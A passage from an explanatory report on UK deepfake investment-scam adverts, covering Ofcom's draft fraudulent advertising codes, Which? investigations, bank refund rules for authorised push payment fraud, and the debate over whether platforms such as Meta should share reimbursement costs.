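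Their evidence for urgency was weaker than their case on delay. They wrote that AI was driving a 55% increase in investment scams, but that is UK Finance's figure for the rise in money lost in the first half of 2025, as Which?'s *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* shows. The number of cases rose by 26% over the whole of 2025, according to Lipson. Neither figure separates scams that used AI from those that didn't.

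Lewis continued to campaign through the summer. On *This Morning* he described a letter from a 78-year-old who had lost their life savings to a deepfake of him, and said such cases happened daily. At the start of July he said he was "losing this battle" (Puri, 2026, *'I'm Losing This Battle'*). Ofcom published its drafts nine days after Puri's report. The campaign probably did not determine the timing, since ministers had already promised the consultation for that summer.

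Ministers have mainly replied that the Act already covers fraud. Narayan told Parliament in April that fraud is a "priority offence", so platforms must already reduce the risk of criminals using their services and remove scam content. This is true of users' posts, but the question was about fraudulent advertising, and the specific duties on that are not yet in force. When another MP asked what enforcement action Ofcom had taken against platforms hosting scam adverts, Narayan (2026), in *Social Media*, described Ofcom's powers and the coming consultation but named no enforcement action.

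Ofcom has replied that platforms "do not need to wait" for the final codes. They can improve now, but Lewis and Hoult argue that platforms lack the incentive to add checks that would slow down advertising sales. The delay matters because Ofcom's encouragement doesn't change that incentive, and only an enforceable duty would.

### Whether the drafts go far enough

Lewis's most demanding proposal is for platforms to "employ people to vet every advert". He points out that broadcasters and newspapers have to vet theirs, and he told one technology company that scam adverts were a technology problem only because the company had chosen to make them one. Ofcom thinks there are too many adverts for people to vet them all, and has left automated scanning to its later measure on proactive technology.

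Human reviewers would also miss some scams because of cloaking. But fake adverts featuring Lewis should be among the easiest for a platform to catch. He does no adverts, so any advert in which he appears to recommend an investment is fake. Meta has built facial recognition to detect this kind of celebrity scam, according to Tobitt. If adverts with his face still get through, platforms will find it even harder to protect celebrities who appear in genuine adverts.

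The comparison with newspapers also has a weakness, because newspaper websites can carry scam adverts. MoneySavingExpert (2026) warned in May about a fake Lewis advert that readers had seen on Instagram and on the websites of The Guardian, The Times and The Independent. Which?'s *How scammers use ads to target you on trusted websites* explains that news publishers often can't control adverts that arrive through the automated open-display market. The fraudulent advertising duties won't cover those publishers' sites.

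Campaigners had hoped that a separate government project, the Online Advertising Programme, would fill this gap. MoneySavingExpert's *MSE response to Online Advertising Programme consultation* (2022) asked the government to recognise fake brand endorsements as well as fake celebrity ones, because scammers also copied the MoneySavingExpert name. Two years later, Lewis complained that the rules still didn't cover display adverts.

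Which? is more positive about the drafts than Lewis is about the government in general. Concha called them "a significant step" towards holding technology companies accountable. But she described the timetable as "very problematic", and said Ofcom must prove that the codes can shut down scams and must impose tough penalties on firms that fall short. Lipson reports that Meta was already in court trying to reduce the fines Ofcom could impose.

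The drafts also contain much of what Which? had requested. In *The Ofcom consultation on Call for evidence*, its response to the 2024 call for evidence, Which? asked for the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks use to confirm who they are dealing with. Platforms would check that an advertiser had a valid identity and no links to earlier fraud. Ofcom's account checks would cover most of this. Which? also recommended tools that compare web addresses with lists of suspected scam sites, and machine learning to spot suspicious adverts, but these belong to the proactive technology measure that the July drafts left out.

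MoneySavingExpert also responded in 2024, and says it wants rules that "have teeth" and guidance that puts consumers' experiences first. Ofcom has promised in its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation response form* (2026) to publish all non-confidential responses to the 2026 consultation.

### What Which?'s investigations can show

In late 2023, Which? researchers searched five social networks and two search engines for scam adverts, as described in *Scam adverts*. In Meta's advert library they found adverts imitating retailers such as Currys and Marks & Spencer. They also found a fake BBC website that used Lewis's image. In 2025 they found eight deepfake videos promoting cryptocurrency schemes on YouTube, and that year Which? received more than 200 reports of investment scams through its reporting tool. Which? also investigated adverts on news websites and found a deepfake of Richard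 Branson promoting a quack cure for diabetes.

The investigations are good evidence that deepfake scams get past the platforms' checks. The researchers found the adverts without special access, so a platform with its own data should have been able to find them too. The researchers also identified the scammers' tactics, as well as specific adverts for platforms to remove.

The investigations can't show how common the adverts are. The researchers searched for scams rather than randomly sampling what users see, so the eight videos they found could be most of the scams on YouTube or a tiny fraction of them. The number of reports to Which? depends on how many people know about its reporting tool. Repeating the same search each year would give some idea of the trend, but the investigations covered different sites and different kinds of scam.

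Some of the YouTube deepfakes may also have been ordinary uploads, not paid adverts. For those, the remedy would be for Ofcom to enforce the Act's existing duties on illegal content.

To measure prevalence, researchers would need a random sample of the adverts platforms show, weighted by how many people see each one. The platforms hold that data. Ofcom's proposed advert library would let outsiders search for scams more thoroughly, but keyword searches would still mostly find scams researchers already know to look for. LADbible's *Martin Lewis issues urgent warning over ads using his face* (2026) reported on 4 November that Lewis was still warning people about the adverts.

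## Should platforms pay when a deepfake advert defrauds someone?

When a deepfake advert persuades someone to transfer money to a fraudster, the victim's bank often has to refund them, but the platform that sold the advert doesn't have to pay. Banks and payment firms want platforms to share the cost. Technology companies reply that arguing over liability gets in the way of stopping the criminals.

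### What banks have to refund

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the current rule on authorised push payment fraud, in force since 7 October 2024. When a fraudster tricks a customer into making a transfer, the customer's bank or other payment firm must refund them, normally within five business days. The firm that received the money then pays half of the refund. If a victim loses £10,000 and their bank deducts the maximum excess of £100, the refund is £9,900 and each firm pays £4,950.

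A firm has to refund at most £85,000 per claim. It can refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent, and it can reject claims that arrive more than 13 months after the last payment. It can't apply the negligence exception or deduct an excess if the customer is vulnerable. Banks get no exception for having good checks, so a bank can owe a refund without having done anything wrong.

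In the first 18 months, firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covers.

The refund rule's exclusions matter a lot for deepfake adverts, because many of these adverts promote cryptocurrency. The rule doesn't cover international payments, or cases where the victim moves money to their own account at a crypto exchange and then pays the fraudster in cryptocurrency. Someone who believes a deepfake of Martin Lewis and buys bitcoin may therefore have no right to a refund under the rule. UK Finance (2026), whose figures include frauds outside the rule, puts total losses from authorised push payment fraud at £576.4 million in 2025. Banks refunded £354.3 million (61%), leaving victims about £222 million out of pocket.

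### Why a fine doesn't help the victim

The Act gives victims no equivalent claim against a platform. Its duties on fraudulent content don't require platforms to reimburse anyone, as CoinGeek's *UK payments body urges platforms to help front APP fraud costs* notes. Once the fraudulent advertising duties are in force, Ofcom will be able to fine a platform that breaches them, but the money will go to the state, not to the victim or the bank that refunded the victim.

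Because the Act's duties concern a platform's systems, a platform could comply and still show an advert that costs someone £50,000. It would not be fined, but it would owe compensation if platforms had to pay on the same terms as banks. Lawmakers could instead make platforms pay only when they were at fault, which is a much milder proposal.

### The case for sharing the cost

Banks argue that they encounter the fraud at its last step, when the victim may already have spent weeks talking to the fraudster and trusts them completely. The Payments Association's *The new origin of APP fraud* (2026) makes this case on behalf of payment firms, drawing on interviews with ten members, including Barclays, Santander and Revolut. The Association accepts that platforms are not the sole cause of the fraud. It argues that they can reduce the risk because they control the systems through which fraudsters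 find victims, but that they don't face the costs that would push them to do it.

Another argument for making platforms pay is fairness, since they earn money from the advert. Riccardo Tordera Ricchi of the Payments Association told City AM (*Banks push for tech giants to share scam ad costs*) that it "cannot be right" for platforms to benefit while consumers and payment firms bear the losses. The Association wants liability to depend on where each fraud began.

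According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised push payment fraud cases began online in 2025. Victims named a Meta platform as the starting point in 54% of cases in 2023, according to payments regulator data cited by the Payments Association. The payment firm Revolut reported that Meta's share was 44% worldwide in 2025.

These numbers support charging platforms over adverts less strongly than they first appear to. Online platforms accounted for 66% of cases but only 32% of losses, and Meta for 54% of cases but 18% of losses. Most cases are purchase scams, which average about £670 each, by UK Finance's figures, compared with about £14,900 for investment fraud. Phone calls and texts accounted for only 17% of cases but 28% of losses, so charging firms according to losses would take nearly as much from telecoms companies as from online platforms.

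"Online" also covers far more than paid adverts. Revolut traced 17% of its cases to WhatsApp and 21% to Telegram, where the fraud probably began with a message. Other cases began with a listing on Facebook Marketplace. The Payments Association acknowledges that the data often relies on what victims report, and banks may be unable to check it. So nobody knows how much of the refund bill comes from adverts, let alone deepfake ones.

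Banks have an obvious financial interest, because they would save whatever platforms contributed to refunds. Their request has also varied. When UK Finance published figures for the first half of 2025, it wanted technology firms to contribute to reimbursement, FF News reported. In June 2026 it said the government should require them to "contribute financially", but didn't mention reimbursement. That could mean paying into a fund for fraud prevention, which would leave the banks' refund bill unchanged.

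### The case against

techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, wants policymakers to stop debating liability and concentrate on catching criminals and sharing intelligence. It points out that fraud makes up about 40% of crime in the UK but only 1% of police personnel work on it. Charging Meta for a victim's loss would do nothing to arrest the person who took the money.

techUK also says that arguments about reimbursement make companies less willing to "speak freely and share best practice", according to MLex's *UK tech sector calls for fraud initiatives to align with online safety* (2025). This is plausible. If a platform has to pay whenever it knew about a scam, then every warning it passes to a bank might become evidence against it. A law could reduce the problem by protecting information that companies share in good faith.

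The advertising industry emphasises that many companies handle each advert. In *Connecting the dots on fraudulent advertising and transparency*, Coogan Jobes (2026) writes for the industry's trade body, the Internet Advertising Bureau UK (IAB UK), that everyone in the supply chain shares responsibility. The IAB UK's working group has been studying how companies use existing transparency standards. It has found no "silver bullet" and plans to produce a roadmap by the end of 2026.

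Liability would be hard to assign in the open-display market, because the companies in the chain could all blame one another. But most of the large services that Ofcom questioned sell adverts through their own systems, so that difficulty is a poor reason to exempt them.

Liability could also hurt honest advertisers. An advert might earn a platform a few pounds and expose it to a claim for thousands, so the safest policy would be to reject anyone it couldn't easily check. New and small businesses would suffer most. Payment firms similarly worried that their own rule might lead them to stop serving riskier customers. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found no clear evidence of material harm to the payments market in the first year, although stronger checks seemed to make some payments slower or more difficult.

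Meta says it already uses facial recognition against fake celebrity adverts. It also wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March, according to The Record. Asked why the target was not 100%, Meta said verification worked best as part of a "risk-based approach". The target would be more reassuring if it were based on the share of advertisers verified, because a few big companies can account for most of the revenue and many smaller accounts could remain unverified.

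The platforms have as much money at stake as the banks. Liability would add a cost, and stricter checks would lose them some advertising sales.

### Whether platforms have enough reason to act

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, came from scam adverts and other adverts that broke its rules. The documents also described "revenue guardrails", which limited how much scam-related income Meta was prepared to give up. Insurance Business' *Banks absorb the bill for Meta's fraud problem. Insurers are next* summarises the reporting.

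The $16 billion includes income from adverts that broke Meta's rules in other ways, so it is not an estimate of income from fraud alone. The guardrails are more important because they suggest that Meta weighed the removal of scams against lost revenue and sometimes chose the revenue. Meta describes scammers as "determined criminals" who use sophisticated tactics to avoid detection. That is true and helps explain why Meta misses some adverts, but not why it would limit the income it was willing to lose by removing them.

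Making platforms share the cost of refunds might not change Meta's behaviour. If victims of fraud that began online get back the same share of their money as other victims, their refunds came to about £113 million in 2025. If platforms had to pay half, the bill for all of them together would be about £57 million, and the bill for paid adverts alone would be smaller. The Act's maximum fine is 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, which could approach $16 billion for Meta if all its 2024 revenue qualified.

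The Act therefore already allows a much larger penalty than cost-sharing would impose. Liability has the advantage that platforms would pay regularly, without Ofcom first having to investigate and prove a breach. That should get the attention of the managers who decide which adverts to allow. But £57 million a year, split between several of the world's richest companies, may be too little to outweigh the income from dubious advertisers.

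### Whether platforms could find the adverts

Gen Digital found that ten advertisers placed more than half of the scam adverts it identified on Meta's platforms, which suggests that the sources of many scam adverts are easy to find. If an outside company can find them, Meta should be able to as well, because it can also see payment details, devices and account histories.

Gen Digital sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about scams, and the study relies on the company's own judgement of which adverts were fraudulent. The concentration may also be partly an illusion, because a fraudster who places thousands of adverts from one account is easy to count, while one who spreads them over hundreds of accounts looks like hundreds of small advertisers. Still, these objections don't explain why the ten could run so many adverts.

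Nobody outside the platforms knows how many scam adverts people see. The Payments Association cites an estimate by Juniper Research that UK social media users saw scam adverts 95 billion times in 2025. That is at least five per person per day, using Ofcom's assumption of 46 to 52 million users. The highest estimate any platform gave Ofcom was that about 2% of the adverts it showed were fraudulent. If both figures were right, the average person would see around 250 social media adverts every day. That seems high, so either Juniper's estimate is too large or the platforms' estimates are too small.

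This uncertainty is a problem for any liability scheme based on fault. To decide whether a platform should have stopped an advert, a court or ombudsman would need to know what the platform could see at the time, and only the platform has those records.

### Whether liability would reduce fraud

The best evidence on this comes from a study of the first year of the banks' rule, which the payments regulator commissioned from Frontier Economics, a consultancy. It found that average monthly losses from fraud over Faster Payments, the main UK system for bank transfers, were 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Payment firms had also strengthened their checks, and many said the rule was an important reason.

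Frontier couldn't compare firms under the rule with similar firms outside it, because the rule applied to the whole market at once. It relied partly on losses having fallen most at firms that had previously had the most fraud. That is what one would expect if the rule worked, though firms that had an unusually bad 2023 might have improved anyway. But AI and the growth in online payments might have increased fraud without the rule, in which case Frontier's estimate is too low.

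Some of the fraud probably moved to overseas accounts, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses to scams using those accounts grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Before accounting for fraud that moved, the net benefit was £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier then added £18 million for falls in fraud that victims had yet to report and subtracted the full £39 million, so the result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. This is a pessimistic case, since the rule is unlikely to have caused all of the overseas growth.

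The evaluation provides little evidence on the investment scams that deepfake adverts usually promote. Victims can take a long time to realise that an investment is fake, so many relevant claims had not arrived when Frontier collected its data. UK Finance recorded a 40% rise in investment fraud losses in 2025, but it counts cases when banks close them, so many of those frauds will have happened before the rule began.

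Even so, Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* treats the evaluation as evidence that financial incentives work, and part of it is relevant to platforms. The new incentive was clearest for the firms that receive stolen money, which became liable for half of each refund and so had a reason to check their own customers more closely. These firms are in a similar position to platforms because their customer is the fraudster, not the victim.

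The comparison is limited because a transfer record easily identifies which bank should contribute, but doesn't connect the transfer to an advert that the victim saw three weeks earlier. As with Ofcom's codes, fraudsters could also switch to unpaid posts and messages, unless liability covered those too.

### What other countries have done

In June 2026, the UK was still the only country that made banks refund this kind of fraud, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. But the EU has gone further on platforms. Under a deal its lawmakers reached in November 2025, a platform must repay a bank that has refunded a victim if the platform failed to remove the fraudulent content after someone reported it, as Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* explains. Very large platforms and search engines will also have to limit financial adverts to firms authorised in the country concerned, according to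 Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*.

Platforms would be liable only if they ignored a warning, so the rule wouldn't cover people who lost money before anyone reported the advert. A fraudster who replaces adverts quickly could keep most victims outside the rule. The platform also owes money only if the bank has paid first, and EU banks will have narrower duties to refund than British ones. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) describes those duties as covering impersonation fraud and cases where the bank's own safeguards were inadequate. If the bank owes nothing, the victim of a deepfake advert may get nothing from the platform either. A parliamentary committee approved the text in May 2026, and the rules will apply about 21 months after official publication, so there will be no results before 2028.

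Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, allows the government to place anti-scam duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Victims can seek compensation from a company that breached its duties without relying on a bank to pay first, but they must show that someone was at fault. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes banks and telecoms companies cover some phishing losses when they neglect specified duties. It excludes social media platforms and payments that victims authorise, so it offers no test of liability for investment adverts.

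### What the UK government has decided

The government supports refunds by banks but has not proposed that platforms contribute. In May 2025, according to Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords complained that technology companies had no liability for losses. The minister pointed to the Act and promised further action in the coming fraud strategy.

The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), published in March, relies mainly on the Act's duties. It also announced a partnership with IAB UK to clean up the open advertising market, most of which the Act doesn't cover. The government says it will legislate in this Parliament if the partnership and market incentives don't bring enough improvement, but that legislation would address how the market works, not compensation. The law firm CMS, in *Stop! What should organisations Think of the new UK Fraud Strategy?*, noted that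 the strategy doesn't specifically propose further duties on social media companies.

Jonathan Fisher KC, a barrister whom the government had asked to review fraud law, recommended going further in July 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026) describes his two main proposals for platforms: a new criminal offence of failing to prevent fraud on a platform, and a levy on online and communications companies to fund enforcement and fraud prevention. The government could reduce the levy if the companies improved. Neither proposal would directly refund a victim or a bank. Simmons & Simmons expects the levy to be politically difficult because the biggest companies are American and have the US government's support. It also thinks ministers may decide that the Act makes the new offence unnecessary. The government has said only that it will consider the recommendations carefully, according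 to LSE (2026).

When ministers backed Ofcom's proposals on 1 December 2026, Treasury minister Lucy Rigby said the measures would help stop social media from becoming a "scammer's paradise". Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams* mentions no plan for compensation.

The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on changes to the refund rules in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026). It has also promised new data by the end of the year on which platforms fraudsters use (*Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*). The data could strengthen the banks' case, especially if it separates paid adverts from messages and marketplace listings. But the refund rules bind only payment firms, so making platforms contribute would almost certainly require a new law.
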